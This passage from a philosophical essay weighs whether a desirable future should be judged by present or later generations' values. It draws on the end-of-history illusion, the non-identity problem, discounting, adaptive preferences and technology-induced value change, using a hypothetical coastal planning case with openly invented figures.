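A statistical objection goes deeper. Berreby reports it from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Let $x$ be a person's score today and $X$ the unknown score in ten years. Reporters state how far they moved, so their answers estimate the average distance, $E|X - x|$. Predictors give their best guess at the new score, so their answers yield the distance to the average, $|E(X) - x|$. It is a mathematical fact that

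$$|E(X) - x| \le E|X - x|.$$

Someone who is sure that her love of security will shift by two points, but has no idea whether up or down, should predict today's score. The researchers would then record an expected change of zero, even though she knows she will change. Similarly, if each of five favourites has an independent 40 per cent chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer for each, although the chance that at least one changes is about 92 per cent. Quoidbach and colleagues collected the answers about preferences on a four-point scale from certainly the same to certainly different. The coefficient was −0.19 when they reduced these answers to same or different, but −0.06 when they analysed the full scale.

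They also asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and those predicting change still gave lower answers than those looking back. This question largely avoids Ellenberg's difficulty because nobody has to name a direction of change, but it is not about values.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) supplied some of the missing data in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*. They questioned 155 American students twice over a year and 203 graduating students twice over four months, about values as well as personality. Across all their measures, people predicted much less change than occurred ($d = -0.72$, where 0.8 is conventionally a large difference). They also remembered less change than had occurred ($d = -0.51$), which does not support Jarrett's suspicion that memory exaggerates change.

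This does not fully establish that the illusion is real. Ellenberg's inequality applies to these predictions too, and people who answer a questionnaire carelessly on two occasions will seem to have changed when they have not. The only measure that did not show the general pattern was a ten-item personality test, which had been more consistent on retesting than the five-item version. This suggests some of the "actual" change was noise.

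A sturdier finding from Molouki and colleagues concerns the direction of change, with a rise in a desirable trait or value counted as an improvement. On most measures about as many people declined as improved, yet the participants on average expected to improve rather than stay as they were. Uncertainty about direction cannot explain this, because people who had no idea which way they would change should have predicted no net gain.

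Research showing that people underestimate how much personality changes should not settle whether they also underestimate how much values change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) found that 887 Americans rated personality traits as among the most stable things about a person. But data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that traits change about as much over a lifetime as self-esteem or life satisfaction. The researchers say this misconception seems unique to personality. Of the 32 items they compared, the importance of religion, which is the closest to a value, showed the smallest total change with age.

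All these studies concern change within a life, but a planner needs to know about change between generations, and either can happen without the other. Suppose everyone loves wild places at 20 and wants a warm house near the shops at 60. Each person changes a great deal and may fail to foresee it, but as long as the mix of ages stays the same, the public of 2100 will rank the three coasts as today's public does. Now suppose that nobody ever changes their mind, but each new generation grows up caring less for wildness. Everyone who predicts no personal change is right, but $V_F$ still ends up far from $V_0$. Jarrett wondered whether people would make the same error about human culture in general. We can't learn this from the experiments, and the records of value change across generations are a different kind of evidence.

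Even if people do expect their society's values to last, this is an objection only to using a survey of today's values as an estimate of tomorrow's, not to the present-values definition itself. An official can apply the definition while fully expecting her grandchildren to find her values absurd. If planners share the optimism of Molouki's students, they may also make the mistake of assuming that whatever replaces our values will be better.

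### "Our" values belong to too few people

Even the evidence about stability comes largely from a few societies. Young (2021) reports in *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* that psychologists have documented the end of history illusion well, at least in "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. In *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, Haas and Omura (2021) found a wider gap between remembered and predicted change among Americans than among Japanese people. Williams says openly that by "we" he means liberal Westerners and Americans in particular.

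The objection from narrowness generalises this. A plan reflects the values of a small group, perhaps the forty people at a workshop or the educated classes of a few rich countries. Other people with just as much at stake hold different values, and the group has no right to speak for them. It is therefore arrogant for the group to call its preferred future desirable without qualification. Sardar's complaint fits better here than under the objection from authority, because the people he defends could speak for themselves if anyone asked them.

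That is also why narrowness is the easiest of the four faults to fix. Organisers can invite more people, though this makes the result somewhat less precise. Or they can describe the result accurately, as the future that forty residents preferred in March, which only makes it sound less grand. Changing to the future-values definition would not help, since a narrow group of officials who try to imagine the people of the next century may well imagine people like themselves.

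Consulting more people does not always lead to better judgments. Opponents of slavery were once a small minority in many countries, and a planner who averaged everybody's opinion would have overruled them. But the people who suffer a wrong usually recognize it even when the rest of their society does not, as slaves did with slavery. A planner who worries about Williams's induction therefore has a good reason to look for people whom the usual consultation leaves out, such as inland families who can no longer afford to visit the beach. They may point out a mistake now that others would not discover for eighty years. This will not work for every mistake, because if we are wrong about seals or the unborn, the victims cannot be consulted.

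### Judging from somewhere

One reply seems to answer every version of the charge. Whoever judges a future must use some values, and only people alive now can do the judging now. Someone who proposes deferring to future generations, perhaps because the world will be theirs or because they will know more, does so for a reason she finds convincing today, so her deference is also a present value. Virmajoki says much the same about research in *Future of Values. Some reflections*. Scholars who tried to study what their successors will find interesting would still be doing present-day science, shaped by the value they place on their successors' interests. He concludes that we have to decide now which futures are ethically tenable, and that the future of values cannot help us decide.

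The reply succeeds against anyone who demands that planners judge the future without a standpoint. Nobody can do that, so planners are not arrogant for failing to.

It does not show that the two definitions are equivalent. A patient follows her doctor's advice for her own reasons, yet the advice may be to give up everything she enjoys. Similarly, a government might decide, on present values, to rank the coasts by $V_F$ as best it can, and then have to prefer the houses when it would much rather have had the dunes. Its present values lead it to defer, but they do not determine the ranking. Virmajoki's conclusion that future values are "of no help" is therefore too strong. We cannot use them to decide whether to defer, but once we have decided to defer, we need to know what they are.

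The reply also doesn't address fallibility. The Romans had to judge by their own values too, and that did not make crucifixion acceptable. People who cannot avoid using their own values can still have the wrong ones, and can have good evidence that they do. They can look for the error through reflective equilibrium, or by listening to people they had ignored. Neither method is likely to expose a mistake that everyone shares and that conflicts with nothing else they believe.

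Williams tries to give an example of such a mistake. Perhaps each human brain contains a second consciousness, subordinate to the one that speaks, and nobody has ever tried to relieve its boredom. He presents this as a possibility his readers have probably never considered, and a planning office could probably do little about it. Officials cannot correct an error that nobody has thought of, but they can avoid leaving the people who eventually think of it too poor, or too tightly bound by old laws, to act.

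## Judging the future by the values of later generations

If the government defers to later generations, it will rank each coast by the values of the people who will live beside it. Its officials then have to decide which of those people count, how to combine their views when they disagree, and what to do if later residents hate what earlier ones liked.

### Choosing a generation

In *Environmental Ethics and Our Moral Relationship to Future Generations*, the law professor Gaba (1999) argues that a decision may affect people who live a hundred, five hundred or a thousand years from now, and that they will not share one set of preferences, even though it is tempting to imagine "the future" as one group.

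In a hypothetical case, officials are choosing between a built-up coast and a wild one. They know what share of each generation would rate its own coast good enough, and they call a coast desirable if that share is more than half.

| Generation | Content with the built-up coast | Content with the wild coast |
|---|---|---|
| Children of today's residents | 80% | 40% |
| Grandchildren | 60% | 55% |
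| Great-grandchildren | 20% | 90% |

If the town builds on the coast, the children are glad of the new houses, and if it doesn't, they resent the high rents. By the great-grandchildren's time, the sea walls leak and the houses are damp if the town built, while people feel lucky to have an empty bay nearby if it didn't. Which coast counts as desirable therefore depends on which generation's judgment the officials use. Only the built-up coast is desirable by the children's judgment, only the wild one by the great-grandchildren's, and both by the grandchildren's.

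The officials could average the generations, which gives 53 per cent for the built-up coast and 62 per cent for the wild one. A plain average gives every generation the same weight, but most economists comparing policies would apply a discount rate, which gives costs and benefits less weight the later they occur. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, with thirty years between generations and a weight of 1 for the children, the grandchildren have a weight of about 0.41 and the great-grandchildren 0.17. The weighted averages are 68 per cent for the built-up coast and 49 per cent for the wild one, so only the built-up coast is desirable.

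In *An attack on the social discount rate*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that it is unjustified to use such a rate, which gives less weight to effects the further in the future they occur. Officials may have good reason to doubt that the walls of some houses will leak in sixty years, and they can allow for that doubt by using probabilities. But if the walls do leak, the houses will be just as damp as if the leak had happened in ten years.

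Disagreement within a generation raises a similar problem. The 20 per cent of children who dislike the built-up coast may find its buildings dull, or their homes may flood every winter. Counting everyone's view equally treats these complaints alike, so the officials might want to give more weight to people who would suffer badly. They also have to decide whether to use their own idea of a fair count or that of later people. A future town might leave such matters to its oldest residents, and officials who assume majority rule would still be judging that town partly by present values.

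When later people can reverse a decision, for instance by removing buildings from a coast, we don't have to choose which generation's values to follow. Gaba therefore thinks that future generations pose a distinct moral problem only when the effects are irreversible and reach people more than two or three generations away, perhaps eighty to a hundred years. We can imagine what our grandchildren will value, since their world will be an extension of ours, and we care about them enough to speak for them. Officials could use his cut-off to decide when the problem arises, but they would still have to choose which of the more distant generations' values to follow.

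### Why "future generations" names no fixed group

The table has a single row for the great-grandchildren, but the two answers would almost certainly come from different people. Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem, and Thomas Schwartz also posed it, in 1978.

Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Contemporary Ethics*, explains how easily small events can change who is born. Millions of sperm are present at a typical conception, so if the parents had stayed up to watch a late film, they would have had a different child or none. A building project has a much larger effect, because it brings in workers who marry local people and affects when couples can afford a family. The resulting children have children of their own, who would not have existed otherwise. Johnson concludes that a phrase such as "those who will be alive in the year 2345" only appears to refer to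 a definite group.

Schwartz drew a disturbing conclusion from this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An act matters morally only if it makes particular people better or worse off.
2. The people who would live beside a ruined coast would never be born if we looked after it.
3. So, as long as their lives are worth living, ruining the coast makes none of them worse off.
4. So, as far as they are concerned, ruining it does not matter morally.

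Almost everyone who discusses the argument rejects its conclusion, but they disagree about where it goes wrong. Alan Carter attacked the second step. He granted that a whole generation's behaviour may decide who is born, but thought it absurd that one person's choice of where to bury a container of radioactive waste could determine the identity of everybody in the future. Johnson replied that even this choice would send traffic down one road instead of another, and that within a year or two the effects would reach every conception. His reply seems right, given how little it takes to change which child is conceived.

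Ernest Partridge disputed the first step instead. His *Future Generations* (2001) lists the problem among several that arise only for people not yet born. In a later reply to Carter, he accepted that the beneficiaries of our policies "disappear" in this way, and argued that we are choosing between possible populations with better or worse lives. Such a choice can matter even if it improves nobody's life in particular. Johnson agrees but asks what makes one population's existence better than another's. His answer is that humanity is itself a living thing, which we can harm or benefit whoever its members turn out to be. Howarth argues that we owe something to the children who exist today, and that they will owe something to theirs. If we ruin the coast, our children cannot both meet that obligation and live well themselves.

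The puzzle does not refute the future-values definition, because the definition ranks each future by the values of whoever lives there and does not require that anyone be worse off. But its defenders cannot say that building houses would disappoint great-grandchildren who want the wild coast, since those people will not exist if the town builds. They also should not count a resident's gladness to be alive as approval of the coast, since a man may owe his existence to a war that brought his grandparents together and still think the war was a disaster.

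The choice also affects how many people there will be. If the built-up coast supports 5,000 people in each generation and the wild one 500, the percentages in the table give 8,000 contented residents over three generations on the built-up coast and 925 on the wild one. The built-up coast is therefore better by total, though worse by plain average. Utilitarians face the same difficulty in deciding whether to maximise total or average happiness. Maximising the total leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and happier one. Maximising the average could favour a very small population, or even a happy last generation that has no children.

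### Equal standing

The simplest reason to define a desirable future by the values of later generations is that they will have to live in it. We usually give people more say over a place the more of their lives they will spend there. Today's planners will not live on the coast in 2150, but later residents will, and their homes will be damp if the sea walls leak.

Gregory Kavka's *The Futurity Problem* (1978), reprinted in part on the teaching site God and the Good Life, supplies a second reason. Kavka argued that if we must make sacrifices for desperately needy strangers alive now, we must also make them for needy future strangers. He did not try to prove that we must make sacrifices for anyone. To support the conditional claim, he examined three differences that might justify favouring the living: future people live at another time, we know little about them, and they may never exist.

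In discussing time, he compared future people with the dead. We have two reasons to give the desires of the dead less weight. Most of those desires concerned matters that are now past, and the dead will not be there to enjoy it if we fulfil the rest. Neither reason applies to future people, because we can still help to satisfy their desires and they will notice whether we did.

He addressed the uncertain existence of later generations by imagining a poor couple who have some children and are thinking of having more. If saving for further children would leave the present ones in serious need, the couple should stop having children. But if they know they will have more anyway, they should give those children the same consideration as the ones they have. A town that expects to have inhabitants in a century is like the couple who know they will have more children.

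Kavka's remarks about the dead also count against the present-values definition, though he was not discussing it. Nearly everyone who ranked the coasts will be dead by the time their great-grandchildren walk on the beach. If the wishes of the dead count for little because they cannot enjoy the result, today's wishes about that beach should also count for little. Defenders of present values can answer that enjoyment is not all that matters. Many people would keep a promise to a dying friend even though she would never know, and those who love the bay want it to last whether or not they are there to see it.

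We can give people's interests equal weight without giving them the final say, just as a teacher may care equally about all her pupils without letting them mark their own exams. Kavka gives us grounds for counting later people's interests as fully as our own, but it would take a further argument to show that their opinion of the coast should settle whether it is desirable.

### Golding's doubt about the good life

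In 1972 the philosopher Martin Golding argued that our ignorance of later people limits what we owe them. Applied to planning, his argument goes like this:

1. We have an obligation to help people achieve a good life only if they belong to our moral community, which requires that our conception of a good life be relevant to them.
2. The further away a generation is, the less likely it is that our conception is relevant to it.
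3. So we may not know enough about remote generations to owe them the realisation of a good life.

Golding's concern with nearer generations was typical of its time. According to the historian Katrina Forrester, political philosophers who began to think about the future mostly considered the short term, and turned to the remote future as they confronted environmental problems in the 1970s.

Kavka answered that we know a good deal about what later people will need. A young man cannot tell whether he will want to spend his retirement travelling, volunteering or drinking beer, but he can be fairly sure that he will want good health and enough to eat. It would be foolish for him to refuse to save just because the details are unclear. Future people will likewise need food, air, space and fuel before they can pursue most other aims.

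This reply is strong against anyone who would leave later people to starve, but it does little to help rank the three coasts, since people could eat and breathe on any of them. Gaba argues that we can know people will prefer clean water to dirty water without knowing how much else they would give up for it. Even a wish to stay alive does not determine how much risk people will accept, because that varies with their wealth, their society and perhaps their temperament. People in one century might happily live behind an ageing sea wall that people in another would consider too dangerous.

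Daniel Callahan wrote that since we cannot know later people's social ideal, we should assume that it will not be very different from ours. Gaba thinks the variety of past attitudes to nature makes this hard to believe. The assumption also creates a difficulty for planners. If officials set $V_F$ equal to $V_0$, they will get the same ranking as under present values while claiming to defer to later generations.

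Golding's first step is also open to dispute. *Justice and Future Generations* says in a note that his account leads to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism", but does not develop the objection. Applied to people alive now, the step might mean that we owe less to a foreign community because its idea of a good life is strange to us. Later people could also lose their claim on us just by changing their minds. Avner de-Shalit, whose view Partridge describes, accepts something like this. He thinks that generations form a community when they respond to one another's culture and share a moral framework, as Americans do when they argue over a constitution written in 1787. As the framework changes, it eventually becomes doubtful whether remote people still belong.

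Golding's argument, even if correct, applies only to the duty to help people live well. We can know that we should not poison a stranger's water without knowing her idea of a good life. A town can therefore have good reason to keep toxic waste out of the dunes even if it does not know whether people in three centuries will value dunes.

### Verdict or evidence

There are two ways to understand why later people's values should affect the ranking. On the constitutive reading, their values make a future desirable. On the evidential reading, their values are evidence of what is desirable but do not make it so, and they may be mistaken, as a surveyor may be about whether a house is sound.

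Taken literally, the future-values definition is constitutive, meaning that later generations' values make a future desirable. On the evidential reading, a future is desirable if it is good enough to aim for, and later opinion is evidence of whether it is. This reading requires a standard that is independent of any generation's values. Moral realists such as Williams believe there is one. Someone who denies that a whole generation's values can be mistaken cannot use later opinion as evidence in this way.

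The difference matters when later generations disagree with one another. If their values are constitutive, the children's approval makes the built-up coast desirable and the great-grandchildren's disapproval makes it undesirable, so the officials need a rule for weighing one against the other. If their values are evidence, the officials can ask which generation was better placed to judge, and it need not be the later one. The great-grandchildren have seen what became of the sea walls, but they may not know how badly families lived before there were enough houses.

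Later generations might also approve of their world by mistake, as residents might love their beach because nobody has told them that the sand is toxic. On the constitutive reading, the residents' approval counts in full unless one also requires that they be informed. But it counts for very little on the evidential reading, because they would approve of the beach whether or not it was safe.

### The "right side of history"

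People appeal to later opinion when they urge others to be on the "right side of history". The American congressman and civil-rights leader John Lewis did so, and Time reports that he considered accountability to our descendants a moral obligation. Danaher mentions judges in American constitutional cases who reached their conclusions partly because they wanted to be on that side. The appeal is more interesting if a judge treats later opinion as evidence about justice. She may simply want to be remembered well, but that motive gives no reason to think her ruling correct.

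Many critics take the phrase "the right side of history" to mean that history follows a course of its own, and object that it does not. *Making Sense of the Right Side of History* (2022) interprets the phrase without assuming such a course, but argues that appeals to it still fail. *The Right Side of History and Higher-Order Evidence* (2018) is more favourable. It treats the best appeals as higher-order evidence (evidence about how well people have judged a question) and models them as virtual elections over what to believe. If careful people who later examine a practice all condemn it, we have some reason to suspect our own reasoning, even before we hear theirs.

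How much reason depends on how closely condemnation follows wrongness, and a calculation with invented numbers makes this clear. Let $W$ mean that a practice is wrong and $C$ that later people condemn it. Someone who has no idea whether it is wrong starts with $P(W) = 0.5$. She thinks later people have a 0.8 chance of condemning the practice if it is wrong and a 0.3 chance if it is not. If she somehow learned that they will condemn it, Bayes' theorem would give

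$$P(W \mid C) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73.$$

So she should become more confident that the practice is wrong, though far from certain. If she learned that they will not condemn it, the probability would fall to $0.10/0.45$, or about 0.22. But suppose later people would have the same 0.8 chance of condemning the practice whether or not it is wrong, perhaps because each generation turns against whatever its grandparents did. Then learning that they will condemn it would leave the probability unchanged at $0.40/0.80 = 0.5$.

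The argument thus depends entirely on the gap between 0.8 and 0.3, and a person's view of moral progress will largely determine how wide she makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics of progress who see history as contingent, if not tragic, but also a recent revival of the idea of progress among moral and political philosophers. Some gap is reasonable to expect, because later people can see a practice's consequences and may no longer profit from it. But they may also have interests that distort their view, so a large gap needs to be justified by the particular case.

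Nobody knows the later verdict, and a forecast of it is weaker evidence than the verdict itself. Suppose the observer has a method that predicts condemnation 70 per cent of the time when it will come and 30 per cent of the time when it won't. The probability that the method predicts condemnation is then 0.62 if the practice is wrong and 0.42 if it is not, so such a prediction raises her confidence that the practice is wrong only to about 0.60. Whether any method is even that accurate is an empirical question.

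A forecast of later values often depends on what the forecaster already believes. Campaigners on opposite sides of a moral question will each tend to expect later generations to agree with them. If either then cites that expected agreement as support, he is counting his own opinion twice. This may be part of why, as Time puts it, the hope of vindication has inspired moral courage in the face of oppression but also "the moral recklessness of oppression itself". A ruler who is certain that later generations will approve of what he did has little reason to listen to the people who object now.

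Approval can fail as evidence in the same way as condemnation. If the government lets the coast decay and teaches everyone not to mind, later residents will probably approve whether or not the decay is bad. An observer who began with a 0.5 probability that the decay is bad should keep that estimate, however many residents say they are content. On the constitutive reading, however, their contentment would make the neglected coast desirable.

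## When present choices shape later values

The government that lets its coast decay and teaches people not to mind is deliberately shaping their values, which every government does to some extent by accident. Children who grow up among dunes tend to care about dunes, and those who grow up in a seaside town learn to like what it offers. This is awkward for officials who want to follow the values of later people, because their own decision will help form those values.

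Virmajoki turns this fact into an argument in *Future of Values. Some reflections*. It has four steps:

1. To steer towards a future because later people will find it desirable, we need some set of later values to consult.
2. What later people value depends on what we choose now, just as the rest of their world does.
3. So before we choose, there is no single set of later values to consult.
4. So the values of later people cannot be our reason for choosing one future over another.

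The first three steps seem right, but the fourth does not follow. Parents choosing between two schools can ask where their daughter would be happier, even if they know that each school would give her different tastes. A planner who uses the future-values definition asks a similar question about each coast. But different people would judge each future, so the planner can raise a future's score by changing who will judge it. The worst case is the one Virmajoki describes, a moral catastrophe that the people who inherit it consider perfect.

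A future $F$ is self-endorsing if it ranks high by its inhabitants' values, $V_F$, because choosing $F$ helped to produce those values. Such a future is not always sinister. A town that gives up public hangings and raises children who find them revolting has made one. Not every choice leads to a self-endorsing future, because people sometimes grow up to hate what their parents built.

Virmajoki tries to narrow the candidate futures by asking for scenarios in which people's values fit their circumstances. He would reject a scenario in which people greatly admire science but give it no money, since people who admired it that much would fund it. A planner could likewise reject a scenario in which a coast is neglected although its rich residents love their harbour, because they would repair it. She could not reject one in which the residents have stopped caring about harbours, since their values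 would fit the coast's condition. Virmajoki accepts that many such futures would remain and that the method gives no grounds for choosing among them.

### The coast in numbers

Suppose researchers could score each plan out of 10, once by present values and once by the values of the people who would grow up under it. The scores here are invented.

| Plan | Score by present values | Score by the values the plan produces |
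|---|---|---|
| Keep the coast wild | 8 | 9 |
| Build on it | 4 | 9 |
| Neglect it and teach people not to mind | 1 | 10 |

An official keeps the coast wild under the present-values definition and neglects it under the future-values definition. The neglected coast later gets the highest score because the teaching has removed every source of disappointment, not because life there is better. People beside the wild dunes still complain about the long drive to the shops, so their coast scores lower.

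The official might try to compromise by giving present values a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and later values the rest. If a plan scores $p$ by present values and $q$ by later ones, its total is

$$wp + (1-w)q.$$

The wild coast then gets $8w + 9(1-w) = 9 - w$, and the neglected coast gets $w + 10(1-w) = 10 - 9w$. The wild coast wins if $9 - w > 10 - 9w$, or $w > 0.125$. The built-up coast gets $9 - 5w$, so it never comes first.

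The present-values definition amounts to $w = 1$ and the future-values definition to $w = 0$, so an official who wants something in between needs a further principle. The wild coast wins if $w$ is above one eighth, which is a small weight, but some attractive principles give even smaller ones. Suppose the official gives each generation an equal vote and every later generation gives the scores in the table. With one present generation and six later ones, $w$ is one seventh and the wild coast wins. With seven later generations the two plans tie, and with eight or more the neglected coast wins. If a generation lasts thirty years, she could reverse her decision by looking about 240 years ahead instead of 180.

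The formula also assumes that a 10 from one population means more satisfaction than a 9 from another. People whose teachers have trained them to be content may simply give high marks. If their 10 equalled only an 8 on the wild coast residents' scale, the neglected coast would get $8 - 7w$ and lose at every weight. To make that correction, someone has to compare the satisfaction of two populations that have different values, even though only one of those populations will ever exist.

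### Plastic trees

Environmental lawyers and planners argued about a real case of this kind in the 1970s. Los Angeles County had installed more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs in the median of a major boulevard because a new culvert had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil, too little for real trees. Vandals tore some down, and the county stopped installing them.

In "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?", published in *Science* in 1973, the planning scholar Martin Krieger argued that people learn to want rare natural environments, partly from advertising. He thought public policy could guide this learning so that people would want the environments society will be able to supply cheaply. Plastic trees and similar devices, he argued, could give most people the feeling of experiencing nature. His argument has some merit. A crowded city may never have enough forest for everyone who would enjoy one,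 and its residents might be happier if they had learned to love parks.

The law professor Laurence Tribe replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, an early version of which appeared in 1974. He criticized policy analysts for taking people's wants as given and looking for the cheapest way to satisfy them. Tribe thought that the most important environmental choices of his time would shape a nation's values about nature as well as carry them out. Such choices alter what people can experience, and so what they come to prefer. An analyst who ignores this fails to see that his own recommendations can change the wants they are meant to satisfy.

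Tribe did not think this connection makes analysis impossible. Analysts could study how choices affect wants and include the effect in their calculations. His deeper objection applies even if they do so perfectly. Suppose they find that, once people have had the right "education", real trees would serve no human want better than plastic ones. If only wants matter, the county should then install the plastic trees, which are cheaper and hardier. Tribe thought this conclusion left out freedom, which on his view means not just following our changing wants but choosing what we shall want, guided by principles we regard as binding on us. A society that adapts its tastes to whatever is cheapest to supply no longer makes that choice.

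Tribe also argued that the method of analysis can change the values it is meant to measure. A woman may want to save a wilderness from strip mining because she feels an obligation to the animals and plants there. To be heard, she has to claim that hikers will lose some enjoyment. If enough people argue like this for long enough, they may come to think of the wilderness only as a source of enjoyment, and soon somebody will compare its dollar value with the coal's. If he is right, officials who ask everyone to score three coasts out of 10 may influence the scores their successors collect.

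Tribe thought plastic trees could be objectionable even if people came to like them, but not simply because they were unnatural. That reasoning would make the existing order sacred, along with its injustices. He proposed that the law recognise rights in natural objects and that public authorities preserve some large wildernesses intact. He hoped that treating nature this way would make us different people from the "manipulators and subjugators" we were in danger of becoming.

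Tribe's remedy also works by shaping later values. If it succeeds, people will approve of the wilderness partly because they learned to respect it from the law. The rating of 9 that the wild coast gets from its own residents has a similar origin. Tribe therefore needs a reason to prefer this kind of teaching to Krieger's. He appeals to principles that can evolve as we change, but he admits that his first steps give very little guidance for deciding actual cases.

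The philosopher Mark Sagoff was more willing to say where the standard comes from. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he argued that people who never encounter unspoiled nature will not acquire a taste for it, and that later generations will want more or less what we leave them and teach them to want. We therefore cannot use their wants to decide what to leave them. Sagoff concluded that if we ought to pass on an environment that fits ideals we know to be good, we may owe this to the ideals rather than to the people who will live there. According to Resources' *Environmental Economics*, he also doubts that satisfying people's preferences contributes much to social welfare.

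Parfit gives an example that supports part of this doubt. Somebody offers to make you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm. You will wake every morning with a strong desire for it, and you will always have plenty of it. You would satisfy many more desires than before, but it is hard to believe that your life would be better. The teaching on the neglected coast resembles the drug, because it creates desires that the ruins happen to satisfy. Yet parents who teach a child to love music and then take her to concerts also create a desire and satisfy it, and they seem to do her good. The difference is presumably that music is worth loving. That judgement requires a standard beyond the child's satisfaction, and Sagoff's appeal to "ideals we know to be good" is only as reliable as our knowledge of which ideals are good.

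### Sour grapes

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The book is about preferences that people adjust to what they can get. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person stops wanting an option because it is out of reach, through a process she neither chose nor noticed. He used the idea to argue against utilitarianism. If people may have reduced their wants to fit their circumstances, it is unclear why satisfying those wants should be the measure of a just society.

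Elster did not condemn every preference that fits a person's circumstances. A woman who cannot afford to travel may deliberately learn to enjoy her garden, which Elster called character planning. Someone else may prefer the country to the town after living in both, which is ordinary learning. Learned preferences tend to survive when the lost option becomes available again, whereas adaptive ones tend to reverse. If the fox gets a ladder and finds the grapes delicious, his earlier dislike of them was only a way to console himself.

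This test works well for the first people on the neglected coast, who remember a sound harbour. If they say they no longer care about it, the government could repair a stretch of wall and see whether they change their minds. The test works less well for their grandchildren. The fox wanted the grapes before he gave them up, but a girl born beside the ruins has never wanted a harbour, so on a strict reading of Elster's account her contentment is not adaptive. A planner who excluded only adaptive preferences would have to discount the first generation's approval and count hers in full, and the damage would become acceptable once everyone who remembered the harbour had died.

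The planner could broaden the idea to cover any preference formed when people have few options. This would include the girl's preference, but probably everyone else's too. Today's residents have never seen the seabird colonies that may have covered their cliffs three centuries ago, and few of them miss the birds. If narrow experience disqualifies the girl's judgment, it also casts doubt on theirs.

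We can still learn something from a modified test, in which the girl spends a summer in a town with a good harbour. If she comes home wanting one, her earlier contentment depended on ignorance, but if she is still as happy with the ruins, her opinion deserves more weight. Planners cannot run this test on people who are not yet born, and once the last wild bay has gone, later generations will be unable to visit one and learn what they are missing.

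### From one life to many generations

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the planner's problem, in which one person must make a choice that will change her own preferences. In "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), Krister Bykvist imagines someone who knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and prefer to be married if he stays single. Bykvist argues that whether you should lead a life does not depend on how you would feel about it if you led a different one. The preference for marriage he would have as a bachelor, for example, is no reason to marry, because he would not have it as a husband.

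This part of Bykvist's theory applies fairly easily to the coast. People raised among the dunes might be horrified by the houses, but if the town builds them, those people will never exist (the non-identity problem again). The future-values definition already follows the rule. But today's people exist whichever plan the government adopts, and the rule does not specify how much weight their opinion should have relative to that of later residents. It also does not protect against the teaching programme, because the people who rate the neglected coast 10 are the ones who will live there.

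In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew considers a woman who must choose between training for the police and training for conservation work, and who expects that police work would make her value conformity more. He proposes that she should decide by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. The formula with $w$ is a simple case of such an average. Pettigrew does not think that rationality requires particular weights, so two people could weight their future selves differently and both be rational.

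This freedom is tolerable for one person, who will live with the result, but less so for a government, where one minister might choose 0.1 and another 0.2 and so leave later people with entirely different coasts. A woman may also reasonably give less weight to a future self whose outlook is remote from her own. But if a generation does the same, later people count for less the more they disagree with it, which defeats the purpose of consulting them. And if past selves deserve some weight, the planner must decide whether the town's dead should have a say.

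One reply to these objections is that generations are not so separate. Makoff and Read argue that we should not think of future generations as a distinct group at another "location" in time, because earlier people create and control the conditions in which later people live. They describe future generations as "who we will become" and think our relation to them is better understood as care than as justice. On this view, humanity does resemble one person who changes over a long life, and Pettigrew's average would be more appropriate.

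However, the most important difference between the two cases is that the woman who joins the police accepts that the job will change her, while the girl beside the ruins never agreed to have her values shaped. Care suggests that parents are a better comparison. They cannot avoid forming their children's values, and we judge them partly by whether they do it for the children's sake. A government that teaches people to like ruins to save money on repairs fails that test. But parents who care about their children need some idea of what is good for them, apart from whether the children will end up satisfied.

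### When a technology changes the standard

Studies of new technologies suggest that planners have less control over later values than they may seem to. These studies start from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A society can easily change a technology when it is new, but does not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become hard to change.

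Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek pointed out in 2019 that values make the dilemma worse, since a technology can change the standards by which people later judge it. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a small display and a camera, to see what people meant when they complained about privacy. Many people felt uneasy about someone wearing the device at dinner, whether or not it was recording. The established idea of informational privacy did not fully cover this complaint, so people developed more specific ideas, including one of privacy in a shared space. Kudina later worked with the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel on a general account of such changes, which van de Poel summarises in *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022).

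In this case the change stayed local and did not alter the general understanding of privacy. Van de Poel contrasts it with the "right to be forgotten". He and Kudina suggest that the internet initially rested on the value of remembering and storing everything. Then people began to suffer for it, as when a teacher lost a job over an old Facebook photograph showing bottles of alcohol. Around 2014, court cases against Google made the new concern more general and lasting. Sometimes a value appears without a predecessor. Van de Poel thinks sustainability did so from the 1980s, when people needed a way to deal with the conflict between economic growth and the environment.

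In these cases, people did not simply learn to approve of what they were given. Google Glass led its critics to define privacy more carefully, and people came to value forgetting after they experienced permanent storage. Choices that shape later values can therefore lead later people to judge more strictly, so a planner should not assume that everyone who grows up in the new houses will rate them 9.

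The contraceptive pill shows how many other causes can contribute to a change in values. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, examines its introduction in the Netherlands, after which a conservative sexual morality gave way to a more liberal one. Condoms, which also allowed casual sex, had existed for centuries. Many people's private values had already begun to shift by about 1963, although the dominant public morality had not. Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe unreliable contraceptives because they did not want to contribute to abortions, but the pill was reliable. Women could also take it for medical reasons, which made it less of a taboo, and by 1976 about 40 per cent of Dutch women used it. Contrary to expectations, the number of abortions hardly changed, perhaps because people who could plan pregnancies became less willing to accept unplanned ones.

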